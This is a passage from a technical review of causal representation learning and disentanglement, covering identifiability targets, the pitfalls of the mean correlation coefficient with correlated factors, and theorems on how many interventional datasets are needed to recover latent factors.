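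Simon and colleagues call the requirement that all combinations occur a non-causal analogue of interventions. They tested the theory with 720 models on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Unconstrained models fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Models trained towards orthogonality often came close to perfect recovery and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. However, the simulation guaranteed that all combinations were possible. In experiments on images, they removed the part of the β-VAE that encourages orthogonality, and DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The factors in those datasets are independent, so the drop supports the role of orthogonality but provides little evidence about correlated factors.

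Barin Pacela and colleagues drop the assumption of factorised support and look for sudden jumps in the density of the data. For example, if a shop charges much more for shoes above size 46, the number of customers might drop sharply at that foot length, whatever their height. A smooth, invertible mixing function can bend such a jump but cannot remove it, so an encoder can learn to straighten it and align it with one latent. The method, called Cliff, requires jumps that occur at the same value of a factor regardless of the other factors. The guarantee is also weaker, because it identifies only which band between jumps a factor falls in. One would learn whether someone's feet are above size 46, but not their exact size.

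### Rabbits at sea

Most of these methods rely on data that include every combination of features, or at least every pair. That is impossible in Wang and Jordan's rabbit example, where no photograph shows a rabbit in front of the sea, because rabbits cannot swim. They attribute the missing combination to an effect of one feature on the other.

But neither feature has to cause the other. If the photographers went either to a meadow or out on a boat, the destination would be a confounder, because it would determine both the background and which animals they could meet. Pasting a rabbit into a picture of the sea would not change the sea, so the features meet Wang and Jordan's causal definition of disentanglement. They still lack independent support because the destination violates positivity. The theorem remains true, but a failed test could mean either that the features are causally entangled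 or that positivity is violated, and we cannot tell which from the photographs alone.

The failure also affects training. Suppose an encoder has a perfect sea latent and a perfect rabbit latent, each 0 or 1. The missing combination, (1, 1), is a distance of 1 from the nearest real photograph, so IOSS is 1. If the encoder adds 0.4 to the rabbit latent whenever the background is the sea, the other animals at sea move to (1, 0.4), which is 0.6 from (1, 1), and IOSS falls to 0.6. IOSS is lowest, at 0.5, when the encoder adds 0.5. A penalty on IOSS would therefore push a perfect encoder towards mixing the two features.

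Conditional mutual information does better here if the photographs have labels. Among the animals that are not rabbits, the mixed rabbit latent changes with the background, and the penalty detects this. The penalty cannot detect an encoder that goes wrong only for rabbits at sea. The recombination method could penalise the correct answer, since a diffusion model trained without any rabbits at sea may well score one as unrealistic. But it might not, because the method generated scenes with one or four objects after training on scenes with two or three.

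Simon and colleagues avoid the conflict through their definition of separate factors. They count altitude and temperature as separate because there are heated rooms on mountains, even though altitude affects temperature outdoors. By the same standard, "rabbit" and "sea" are not separate factors of these photographs, and would become separate only if someone photographed a rabbit at sea.

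## What does recovery up to permutation and elementwise transformation mean?

IRS and IOSS evaluate a trained encoder. Researchers in causal representation learning study which data and assumptions would guarantee a good one. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) defines causal representation learning as the task of inferring unobserved causal variables, and the causal relations between them, from high-dimensional observations. The unobserved variables are the factors. Their relations form a causal graph, with an arrow from each factor to those it directly affects.

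Researchers in this field call the factors identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them up to a stated ambiguity. Some ambiguity always remains, because unlabelled images do not reveal which latent is which or what units it uses. The usual target is

Z_j = ψ_j(G_π(j)) for every latent Z_j.

In recovery up to permutation and elementwise transformation, π is a permutation, which matches each latent to a different factor, and each ψ_j is an invertible function of one variable.

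Take the photographs of a wall and a light switch, and replace the switch with a dimmer that runs from 0 to 1. The two factors are the dimmer's setting and the wall's brightness, with

brightness := 80 × dimmer + daylight.

An encoder meets the target if its first latent is the logarithm of the brightness and its second is the negative of the dimmer's setting. An encoder whose latents are the dimmer's setting and "brightness − 80 × dimmer" does not, because its second latent depends on both factors.

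### Why order and scale stay unknown

The order of the factors is arbitrary. If we swap two factors and swap the matching inputs of the mixing function, every photograph stays the same. The scale of each factor is also arbitrary, because a mixing function that receives the logarithm of the brightness can first undo the logarithm and then produce the same photographs.

Experiments don't remove this ambiguity. Setting the brightness to 50 gives the same photographs as setting its logarithm to log 50. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any intervention on the factors, an intervention on equally many of the renamed and rescaled factors produces the same distribution of images. Only outside information, such as labels for a few photographs, could determine the names and units. If the graph is also unknown, its arrows must match the renamed factors, so in the successful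 encoder above, the arrow must run from the second latent to the first.

The unsuccessful encoder explains ordinary photographs just as well. Its latents are the dimmer's setting and the daylight, which are independent, and a mixing function can compute the brightness from them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this a spurious ICA solution, after independent component analysis, a family of methods that search for independent sources. They prefer brightness to daylight because causal variables are the ones on which interventions are defined, so if the experimenter sets the brightness, brightness is the factor. This is a principled way to decide which variables count as factors, but the answer depends on which interventions are available.

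### Stronger and weaker targets

The target is stricter if the mixing function is known to be linear, so that each pixel is a weighted sum of the factors. Replacing a factor with its logarithm would make the mixing function non-linear, so the recovered factors may differ from the true ones only in their order and by a constant multiplier for each factor. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) call this scaling consistency in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*.

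With soft interventions and linear mixing, researchers often aim for a weaker target, recovery up to ancestors, which allows each latent to be a linear function of its own factor and that factor's direct and indirect causes. The latent "brightness − 80 × dimmer" is then acceptable. A soft intervention might change only how much the daylight varies and leave the dimmer's effect alone. The photographs would then look the same whether one described the change as an intervention on brightness or on daylight.

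Recovery up to surrounding parents lies in between. It allows the latent for factor A to mix in factor B only if B directly affects A and every factor that A directly affects. Suppose factor 1 directly affects only factors 2 and 3, which both directly affect factor 4. Recovery up to ancestors allows the latent for factor 4 to mix all four factors. Recovery up to surrounding parents excludes factor 1 from that mixture and requires the latents for factors 2 and 3 to each depend only on their own factor.

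In recovery by blocks, a group of latents must determine a group of factors and depend on no other factors, but the latents may mix the factors within the group. The encoder that used polar coordinates, for example, recovers horizontal and vertical position as a block. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe this kind of recovery as weaker but often more realistic.

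Varici and colleagues cite proofs that several of these targets are the best achievable without further assumptions. With hard interventions on every factor, the best achievable result is recovery up to an elementwise transformation for general mixing and up to scaling for linear mixing. With soft interventions, it is recovery up to ancestors.

### From recovery to zero disagreement

Elementwise recovery gives zero PIDA. If Z_j = ψ(G_i), setting G_i to g_i fixes the latent at ψ(g_i), so also setting the other factors does not change its average. This holds even if the factors are correlated or causally linked.

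Conversely, zero PIDA implies elementwise recovery only if each factor is captured by exactly one latent and that latent is an invertible function of the factor. Without noise, a latent with zero PIDA depends on no factor other than its own, but it may not determine that factor. For example, it could be constant, or it could be the sine of an angle. An encoder could also copy the brightness into two latents and omit the dimmer.

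Zero PIDA allows each latent to depend on only one factor. If there are also as many latents as factors, and the latents together determine all the factors, then the latents recover the factors up to permutation and elementwise transformation. Every factor must affect at least one latent, because otherwise that factor could change alone without changing any latent. Since there are equal numbers of each, every factor matches exactly one latent. Each latent must also take a different value for each value of its factor, or two different scenes would have the same encoding.

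| Target | Example of an allowed latent | Does the target guarantee zero PIDA? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 2 × brightness | Yes |
| Elementwise | log(brightness) | Yes |
| Surrounding parents | brightness − 80 × dimmer | No |
| Ancestors | brightness − 80 × dimmer | No |
| Blocks | Distance from the centre | Only if the test treats the block as one group |

These arguments require that the factors can take any combination of values. The two-printer workshop doesn't meet this requirement because it never makes blue spheres. The earlier latent that responds to colour only in spheres is therefore an invertible function of shape in every image the workshop can produce, yet its PIDA is not zero. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every combination of factor values has a positive probability density.

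A physical law can violate that assumption completely. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit in which voltage equals current times resistance. If all three count as factors, a latent equal to the voltage can be written as a function of one factor (voltage) or of two (current and resistance). No test could change the current while holding the voltage and resistance fixed.

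### Factors that cause one another

The dimmer affects the brightness, so these photographs do not come from a disentangled causal process. The recovery target can still be met, because it constrains only how the latents depend on the factors, not how the factors depend on each other. A perfect brightness latent changes when someone turns up the dimmer but still has zero PIDA.

Suter and colleagues exclude causal effects between factors by definition, but researchers trying to discover a causal graph cannot assume that those effects are absent. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, therefore distinguish causal representation learning from earlier work on disentanglement, which they describe as assuming independent factors. That description is too broad, because Suter and colleagues allow factors to be correlated through confounders.

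The model used by von Kügelgen and colleagues is stricter about confounders. Each factor has its own noise, independent of the noise in the others, so no hidden variable can affect two factors. The two-printer workshop violates this condition. Listing the printer as a third factor would not help. Their mixing function must be invertible, so each image would have to determine the printer, but both printers make red cubes.

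One could instead draw an arrow from colour to shape, as in the single-printer workshop, but that model would match the ordinary images and still get the interventions wrong. Suter and colleagues explain correlation between factors through hidden common causes and allow no effects between the factors, while von Kügelgen and colleagues allow such effects but no hidden common causes.

### What one can do without the units

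Even perfectly recovered factors are less useful when their scale is unknown. Turning the dimmer from 0 to 1 always raises the brightness by 80. But if the latent is the natural logarithm of brightness, the same action raises the latent by 2.2 when the daylight is 10 and by 1.6 when the daylight is 20. Yao and colleagues point out that elementwise recovery is therefore not enough to estimate an average treatment effect, the average change in an outcome due to a treatment, when the treatment or the outcome is a recovered factor. One would need to know the factor's true scale or use a measure that does not depend on scale.

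Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that one such measure, the strength of a causal influence, is unaffected by this ambiguity. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the factors' original distribution and the distribution that results from cutting an arrow and giving the affected factor an independent copy of its cause. With only two factors, this equals their mutual information, which is the same whether one of them is expressed as brightness or as the logarithm of brightness.

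Adjusting for a confounder only requires comparing cases in which it has the same value, so its units are not needed here either. Those cases still match after an invertible transformation of the confounder. Yao and colleagues note that several confounders can even remain mixed together, so recovering them as a block can be enough.

### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers usually check whether a method has recovered the factors by running it on simulated data, where they know the true factors. The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis from 2020 to 2025. MCC was the main score in 25 of them, R²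 in nine and DCI in two.

To compute MCC, one takes the absolute correlation between every factor and every latent, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages the correlations in that pairing. The pairing allows for the unknown order of the latents. A change of units doesn't affect the absolute Pearson correlation, but a nonlinear transformation can lower it. If a factor is standard normal and its latent is the factor cubed, recovery is perfect but the correlation is only 0.77. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, has an absolute value of 1 for any continuous invertible function.

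A more serious problem arises when the factors are correlated. Suppose again that foot length G_1 and height G_2 are standard normal variables with correlation 0.8, and the latents are G_1 and G_1 + G_2. The first latent is perfect. The second depends equally on both factors, but its correlation with height is

(1 + 0.8) / √(2 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.95.

MCC is the average of 1 and 0.95, or about 0.97. A reader who saw only this number would probably conclude that the method had recovered both factors. The table shows how MCC changes with the correlation for this and other pairs of latents.

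| Latents | Correlation 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G_1 and G_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G_1 and G_1 + G_2 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| G_1 + G_2, twice | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| G_1 + G_2 and G_1 − G_2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The third row is the most worrying because its two latents are identical. They cannot be used to distinguish a tall person with small feet from a short person with large feet, but their MCC is still 0.95 when the correlation between height and foot size is 0.8. Joshi and colleagues derive the general formula and conclude that MCC approaches 1 for entangled latents as the factors become perfectly correlated.

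The last row is an exception. MCC falls there as the factors grow more alike, because their difference becomes less correlated with either one. Träuble and colleagues found roughly this sum-and-difference pattern in VAEs trained on strongly correlated factors, and MCC would detect it. The inflation therefore depends on the kind of mixing, which an experimenter doesn't know in advance.

MCC can still help compare models on the same data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated 50 processes in which one factor caused the other, and fitted models with right and wrong assumptions about the graph and the intervention targets. Only the models with the right assumptions scored close to 1. The correlation between factors was the same for all the models, so it alone cannot explain the difference.

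MCC also doesn't account for missing factors when there are fewer latents than factors, because it averages only over matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues show that an encoder that keeps only one of ten factors can score 1. For correlated factors they recommend R², which measures how well a regression on all the latents predicts each factor. R² would reveal both the missing factors and the duplicated sum, but it doesn't measure how the latents divide up the information. The latents G_1 and G_1 + G_2 get a perfect R², since subtracting the first from the second gives the height exactly.

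An experimenter who controls the factors can avoid the inflation by testing the encoder on data in which they vary independently. MCC for G_1 and G_1 + G_2 then drops from 0.97 to 0.85, which is still high for a pair in which one latent is thoroughly mixed. Interventions expose the mixing directly. If sex is the only reason height and foot length are correlated, setting the height and then also setting the foot length two standard deviations above average gives the second latent a PIDA of 2, however strongly they are correlated.

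## Which interventional datasets are enough to recover the factors?

Ordinary photographs cannot show whether a scene's second factor is the wall's brightness or the daylight, no matter how many are collected. To recover the factors up to permutation and elementwise transformation, researchers therefore compare several datasets from the same causal system. Each dataset, or environment, contains images collected under one fixed set of interventions, possibly none. The interventions change how some of the factors are generated, but the mixing function stays the same. The theorems differ in how many environments they require and how much a researcher must know about the interventions in each.

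### What cancels between two datasets

Write N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. To keep the numbers simple, rescale the dimmer example so that the dimmer's setting s follows N(0, 1) and

brightness b := s + daylight,

where the daylight also follows N(0, 1). Now suppose an experimenter controls the brightness directly, whatever the dimmer and the daylight are doing. For one dataset she draws each scene's brightness from N(0, 1), and for another from N(1, 1). Both are perfect interventions, because the dimmer no longer influences the brightness.

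The density of an image is the density of the factors behind it, divided by how much the mixing function stretches volumes at that point:

- p_1(x) = p(s) × p_1(b) / stretch(s, b)
- p_2(x) = p(s) × p_2(b) / stretch(s, b)

The stretch is the same in both lines because the camera is the same, and so is the dimmer's distribution. Dividing the second line by the first leaves p_2(b) / p_1(b), and the logarithm of this ratio is

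b²/2 − (b − 1)²/2 = b − 1/2.

An image with brightness 2 is therefore about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as common in the second dataset as in the first, whatever the dimmer's setting and however the camera turns factors into pixels. We can estimate this ratio without knowing the mixing function by training a classifier to distinguish images from two equally large datasets. For an image with brightness b, the ideal classifier's log-odds in favor of the second dataset are b − 1/2, which gives the brightness exactly, up to a constant shift.

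Additional factors don't change the result. Each factor contributes one term to the density, which is its probability given its direct causes. Only the intervened factor's term differs between the datasets. The terms for factors that respond to the brightness still cancel, because those factors respond the same way in both datasets. But the argument fails if the experimenter changes the lens between the two datasets, since the same image could then come from different factor values.

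The ratio is not always a good latent by itself. If the second dataset used N(0, 4), with the same mean but a wider spread, the log ratio would be 3b²/8 − ln 2, which is the same for b and −b. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore use the ratio to rule out encoders. Suppose another encoder also explains both datasets through perfect interventions on a single latent, say Z_2. Its ratio must then be a function of Z_2 alone, and the two ratios must agree on every image:

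r_Z(z_2) = r(b).

Changing any latent other than Z_2 does not change the left side, so r(b) cannot change either. Differentiating with respect to z_1 gives 0 = r′(b) × ∂b/∂z_1. If r′(b) is not zero, ∂b/∂z_1 must be zero, so the brightness depends only on Z_2.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues require the slope r′ to be non-zero everywhere, which excludes the example with the wider spread, because its curve is flat at b = 0. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows isolated flat points like this one. A whole flat region would be a problem because, if two factors each had one, someone could twist the two together where both are flat without changing any dataset, like the twist at the centre of a square that independent support failed to rule out.

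### When the causes stay in the ratio

A soft intervention on the brightness might be opening the curtains, which raises the average daylight by 1 but leaves the dimmer working. The table compares this with other pairs of datasets.

| First dataset | Second dataset | Log ratio, second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness set from N(0, 1) | Brightness set from N(1, 1) | b − 1/2 |
| Ordinary photographs | Curtains opened | b − s − 1/2 |
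| Ordinary photographs | Brightness set from N(0, 1) | s²/2 − bs |
| Ordinary photographs | Dimmer set from N(1, 1) | s − 1/2 |

In the second row, the ratio depends on the dimmer's setting because the brightness depends on it in both datasets. A classifier trained on these datasets would learn the daylight, b − s. In the third row, one perfect intervention on the brightness does not remove this dependence, because the dimmer still affects the brightness in the ordinary photographs. A factor with causes needs two perfect interventions for the ratio to depend on that factor alone. The dimmer has no causes in this model, so one intervention and some ordinary photographs are enough for it.

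Varici and colleagues turn this pattern into an algorithm that uses the score, a list of how fast the log density changes as each factor increases. A soft intervention changes the score only for the intervened factor and its direct causes. Two perfect interventions on the same factor produce scores that differ only for that factor. The algorithm therefore searches the encoders that allow perfect reconstruction for one whose latents show as few score differences as possible. It estimates the scores of the images once, then uses the derivatives of each candidate's decoder to convert them into scores for that candidate's latents.

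Suppose a correct encoder has latents s and b, and a rival has latents s and b − s. For the two perfect interventions, the log ratio is b − 1/2. It changes at rates of 0 and 1 with the correct encoder's latents, but at rates of 1 and 1 with the rival's, because b is the sum of the rival's latents. The search chooses the correct encoder because the log ratio changes with only one of its latents. For the opened curtains, the rates are −1 and 1 for the correct encoder but 0 and 1 for the rival, so the same search would choose the rival, which has the daylight (b − s) as a latent instead of the brightness (b).

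### Two factors, then many

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that three datasets are enough to recover two factors: one of ordinary data and one from a perfect intervention on each factor. The mixing function can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse, and the causal model can take any form that satisfies a few conditions. One is faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel exactly, as they would if turning up the dimmer also closed a blind that blocked as much light as the dimmer added. The researcher has to know which dataset is the ordinary one, but not which factor each intervention targeted.

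Comparing the ordinary data with the intervention on the dimmer recovers the dimmer. The other latent might still combine the brightness with the dimmer's setting, but the intervention on the brightness rules this out. In that dataset, brightness is independent of the dimmer, and the rival encoder's two latents must also be independent of each other. So at every setting of the dimmer, the function from latent to brightness must map the same latent distribution to the same brightness distribution. Only two smooth invertible functions of one variable can do this, one increasing and one decreasing, and the function cannot switch between them as the dimmer changes. It is therefore the same at every setting.

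This argument assumes that the encoder attributes each intervention to the right factor. To rule out a swap, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a genericity condition, which uses the ratio of the brightness's density under intervention to its ordinary density given the dimmer. Some function of this ratio must average differently in the ordinary data than in the data with an intervention on the dimmer. For the interventions in the last two rows of the worked example's table, the log of the ratio averages −0.5 in the ordinary data and −1 when the experimenter sets the dimmer, so the condition holds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that only interventions finely tuned to the causal model would violate it.

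For any known number of factors, they require two different perfect interventions on each one, so ten factors need 20 datasets. Ordinary data are then unnecessary, but the researcher must know which datasets form a pair, for example because they come from the same apparatus at two settings. The researcher does not need to know which factor each pair targets, but Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that this relaxes the requirements less than it seems to. The numbering of the factors is arbitrary, so someone who knows the pairs can call the target of the first pair factor 1, the target of the second pair factor 2, and so on. They prove that for interventions on single factors, knowing the pairs is equivalent to knowing the targets up to reordering.

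Varıcı and colleagues removed this requirement. In their theorem, the researcher has two collections of datasets, each with one perfect intervention on every factor, but does not know which datasets in the two collections intervene on the same factor. The researcher can match them using one more dataset, collected without interventions, so the theorem uses 21 datasets for ten factors. It also does not assume faithfulness.

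The published simulations are small. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that in most of their 50 simulated two-factor processes, the model with the right causal assumptions also gave the highest likelihood to new data, so likelihood can help to choose the graph and the intervention targets. They also tried three factors with only one intervention on each, although their theorem for many factors assumes two. When given the causal order, the models still recovered the factors approximately, which suggests that two interventions per factor may not always be necessary.

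Some predictions don't require recovering the factors at all. Varici and colleagues show that one can extrapolate from interventions on single factors to combinations that nobody has tried. If p_0 is the density of the ordinary images, and p_A and p_B are the densities under interventions on factors A and B, then the density under both interventions is

p_AB(x) = p_A(x) × p_B(x) / p_0(x).

The stretch cancels here too, so someone who only wants to know which images the combined intervention would produce can work directly with the images.

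### Simpler functions, fewer interventions

If the mixing function is linear, one perfect intervention per factor is enough. Suppose one latent of a linear encoder is the dimmer's setting s, and the other is b + c × s, where b is the brightness and c is an unknown number. In the dataset where the experimenter sets the brightness, b and s are uncorrelated, so the two latents are uncorrelated only if c = 0. The intervention only has to determine the number c, whereas with general mixing it has to determine a whole function.

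Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one perfect intervention per factor suffices when the mixing is linear and the causal model is linear with Gaussian noise. Varici and colleagues extended the result to any causal model, still with linear mixing. They describe a 2023 result by Buchholz and colleagues that allows general mixing but requires a linear Gaussian causal model. In such a model, every log ratio is a quadratic polynomial in the factors, like s²/2 − bs in the table. An encoder that transformed the factors nonlinearly would usually make the ratio non-quadratic, so few alternative encoders remain.

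Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, rely on which values occur instead of how often they occur. According to Varıcı and colleagues, the paper first shows that an autoencoder can reduce a polynomial mixing function to a linear mixture plus a constant. It then uses interventions that set a factor to a fixed value. If every scene in a dataset has brightness b = 50 and the dimmer s varies, a latent a × s + c × b can stay constant only if a = 0, which means it depends on the brightness alone.

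One of these interventions per factor is enough for polynomial mixing. Varici and colleagues report that general mixing requires a combinatorial number of them. Ahuja and colleagues also cover soft interventions, if the factors are bounded and have independent support. The shape of the data can then reveal mixtures of factors even when a factor's causes still affect it.

### Soft interventions

Perfect interventions are often unavailable. Ng and colleagues give the example of RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity without necessarily disconnecting the gene from whatever regulates it. Varici and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where an experimenter can choose a joint's angle, but its range may still depend on the other joints.

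Without further assumptions, one soft intervention per factor allows recovery only up to ancestors. Squires and colleagues proved this limit for linear models, and Buchholz and colleagues obtained the same recovery with general mixing. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues showed recovery up to ancestors for polynomial mixing and nonlinear causal models. Stronger recovery is possible when the mixing is linear and the causal model is sufficiently nonlinear. In that setting, Varici and colleagues recover the whole causal graph, and each latent may mix in only its factor's surrounding parents (direct causes of the factor that also directly cause everything the factor directly causes).

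Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) obtained the same level of recovery for general mixing from two soft interventions per factor, provided the researcher knows which interventions are paired. This still permits a mixture of the dimmer and the brightness, because brightness affects nothing else in the model and the dimmer therefore counts as a surrounding parent.

Adding a variable that the brightness affects can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the photographs also show a person whose pupils shrink in bright light. The dimmer affects the pupils only through the brightness, so it is no longer a surrounding parent. The brightness latent must then depend on the brightness alone. If it were the daylight, the pupils would have two direct causes, daylight and dimmer, but the true graph has only one. The pupil latent, now at the end of the chain, is still ambiguous because it may mix in the brightness.

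### Environments that nobody designed

Most of these theorems assume that each dataset involves an intervention on exactly one factor. Ng and colleagues drop that requirement. Their environments can involve soft or perfect interventions on any number of factors at once, and the researcher does not have to know the targets or the pairs. The mixing can be general, but each factor must equal a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. (A second theorem lets the amount of noise depend on the causes.)

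This form reveals the causal order through third derivatives. Let brightness be f(s) plus noise with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log density of the two factors is

−s²/2 − (b − f(s))²/2.

Its second derivative with respect to b is −1 everywhere. The second derivative with respect to s is −1 − f′(s)² + (b − f(s)) × f″(s), which changes with b if f is nonlinear. The second derivative with respect to a factor that affects no others is therefore constant, so differentiating it again with respect to any factor gives zero. The method finds such a factor, identifies its causes, sets it aside and repeats the search among the rest. If f is linear, both second derivatives are constant and can't be used to tell which factor causes the other, so the theorem excludes causal models that are linear in every environment.

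The method recovers the full graph, and it recovers each factor up to mixing with its surrounding parents. An earlier approach by Kun Zhang and colleagues (2024), which used only second derivatives, could not always determine the directions of the arrows. If two factors both affected a third, each latent that approach recovered could still mix all three.

The price is the number of environments. Ng and colleagues need at least

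3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1,

where n is the number of factors and S is the number of factors that affect nothing else. E and T count the links and triangles in a network that joins each factor to its direct causes and joins causes of the same factor to each other. The chain from dimmer to brightness to pupils has three factors, two links, no triangles and one final factor, so it needs 14 environments. A chain of ten factors needs 56, compared with 20 for the theorem with known pairs of perfect interventions. The causal mechanisms also have to vary enough across these environments, so 56 nearly identical datasets would not do.

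Ng and colleagues ran simulations with three factors and two different graphs. In both, two latents each matched one factor, and the third matched less cleanly, as the theory predicts for a factor with surrounding parents. They plot these results but give no summary score.

Linear models need fewer environments. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) requires at least as many environments as factors, so ten could be enough for ten factors. Both the mixing and the causal model must be linear. At most one factor can have Gaussian noise, because independent Gaussian variables, unlike others, can remain independent after being mixed. How strongly each factor's causes affect it must also vary enough between environments. Jin and Syrgkanis had already studied the linear case, but they assumed that the noise had the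 same distribution in every environment. Chen and colleagues object that noise may differ between laboratories with different measuring devices, and their theorem allows for this.

The number of environments can fall much further when each one involves interventions on several factors. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) presents a model in which roughly log d environments are enough to recover d factors up to order and scale, together with the graph and the unknown targets. A logarithm is plausible because each factor can be targeted in a different combination of environments, and ten environments allow 1,024 combinations. *Beyond identifiability* also cites an older result that the number cannot grow more slowly than this, even with directly observed factors and known targets. The log d result depends on the model's assumptions, so it does not contradict the larger numbers for more general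 settings.

Another recent result covers a nonlinear mixing function and a linear Gaussian causal model whose coefficients and noise vary with the context. As *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) summarises it, the factors are recoverable up to order and scale if the contexts vary enough and include a reference condition in which all causal influences vanish. For the dimmer, the reference condition would require a set of photographs taken with its wire cut. This condition largely substitutes for perfect interventions on all the factors at once.

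The table lists the main theorems. The results that use one intervention per factor also use ordinary data. "Each factor" means that the factors are recovered up to order and an invertible function of each one, or up to order and scale in the linear cases.

| Result | Mixing | Causal model | Interventions needed | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | General, two factors | One perfect per factor, plus ordinary data | Each factor |
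| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | General | Two perfect per factor, known pairs | Each factor |
| Varıcı and colleagues | General | General | Two perfect per factor, unknown pairs, plus ordinary data | Each factor |
| Buchholz and colleagues | General | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per factor | Each factor |
| Buchholz and colleagues | General | Linear Gaussian | One soft per factor | Up to ancestors |
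| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear Gaussian | One perfect per factor | Each factor |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear Gaussian | One soft per factor | Up to ancestors |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | General | One perfect per factor | Each factor |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One soft per factor | Up to surrounding parents |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | General | One per factor, to a fixed value | Each factor |
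| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Bounded factors, independent support | One soft per factor | Each factor |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Polynomial | Nonlinear | One soft per factor | Up to ancestors |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | General | General | Two soft per factor, known pairs | Up to surrounding parents |
| Ng and colleagues | General | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Many varied environments, unknown targets | Up to surrounding parents |
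| Chen and colleagues | Linear | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | At least as many varied environments as factors | Up to surrounding parents |

All of these theorems assume unlimited data. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, note that researchers have paid much less attention to estimating the factors from a finite number of noisy measurements. Their method, which pools information within and across environments, recovered the factors more accurately than the alternatives they tried, on both simulated data and partly simulated single-cell protein data. But it assumes linear mixing and requires knowing the causal graph and the intervention targets in advance, knowledge that the identifiability theorems often try to do without.

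### Hidden confounders

The theorems in the table allow factors to affect one another but exclude hidden confounders, so none of them covers the two-printer workshop. Chen and colleagues and von Kügelgen and colleagues both assume independent noise, and Wu and colleagues say explicitly that their version of the assumption rules out hidden confounding.

The density-ratio argument can still work when there is a confounder. Suppose the printer in the workshop influences both the shade and the size of an object, which are continuous and can occur in any combination. The manager ignores the printer and draws each object's shade from N(0, 1) for one batch and from N(1, 1) for another. The sizes still depend on the printer, but they are independent of the shade and have the same distribution in both batches. Their density therefore cancels in the ratio, and the log ratio is again shade − 1/2.

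Comparing one of these batches with the workshop's ordinary output gives a different result. The ratio is then

p(chosen shade) × p(size) / p(shade, size),

which depends on the size because shade and size are correlated in the ordinary output. A factor that shares a confounder with the target enters this ratio just as a cause would, even though neither affects the other.

Pairs of perfect interventions on every factor would therefore still separate the factors. Difficulties arise with less demanding designs, which use ordinary data or soft interventions, and with recovering the graph. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on the absence of hidden common causes in the part of their proof about the graph.

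Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, study what can still be recovered when factors share hidden confounders (the "non-Markovian" case). They believe they are the first to allow such confounders in this problem. The mixing and the causal mechanisms can take any form, as long as they are smooth and the datasets differ enough. But the researcher must know the causal graph, including which factors share a confounder, and the targets of every intervention.

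The method compares two datasets to work out which terms cancel and which factors appear in the remaining terms. A comparison is useful only if some mechanisms change between the datasets and others don't, because every term cancels when nothing changes and none cancel when every mechanism does. From these comparisons, the method builds a map of which factors each latent might still depend on.

In their epilepsy example, sleep affects how a drug treatment works, and the drug affects seizures. Socioeconomic circumstances influence both sleep and treatment but do not appear in the data, which consist of recordings of brain activity. Suppose there are three datasets that differ only in how seizures respond to the drug. The ratios between them involve only drug and seizures, and two such ratios are enough to show that the latents for drug and seizures do not depend on sleep. A fourth dataset,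 in which researchers assign the drug, breaks the link between sleep and the other two factors. The sleep latent then depends only on sleep, and the drug latent only on the drug. The seizure latent may still depend partly on the drug, which is acceptable if the main goal is to separate the drug's effects on the recordings from those of sleep.

No dataset in this example intervenes on sleep, which shows that knowing the graph can reduce the number of interventions below the one or two per factor that most of the other theorems require. But the guarantee doesn't apply if the assumed graph is wrong. The map may also understate which factors can be separated, because the algorithm can miss separable pairs.

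Li, Pan and Bareinboim tested the theory on simulated data, with 200,000 samples per dataset and ten training runs per experiment. In one experiment, two of the four factors shared a hidden confounder, and the only datasets came from two different perfect interventions on one of those two factors. As the theory predicts, the latent for that factor separated from the other three factors. The causal mechanisms in these simulations were linear, and the model received the correct graph.

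## Can before-and-after pairs or time sequences replace controlled interventions?

The theorems on environments compare datasets of unrelated scenes. A pair of images can reveal more because it shows the same scene before and after a change. Suppose G_1 and G_2 are independent standard Gaussian factors, and someone redraws G_1 from the same distribution in every scene. The images taken afterwards have the same distribution as those taken before. Two unpaired datasets would therefore not reveal the intervention, and the latents (G_1 + G_2)/√2 and (G_1 − G_2)/√2 would fit both datasets as well as the true factors do.

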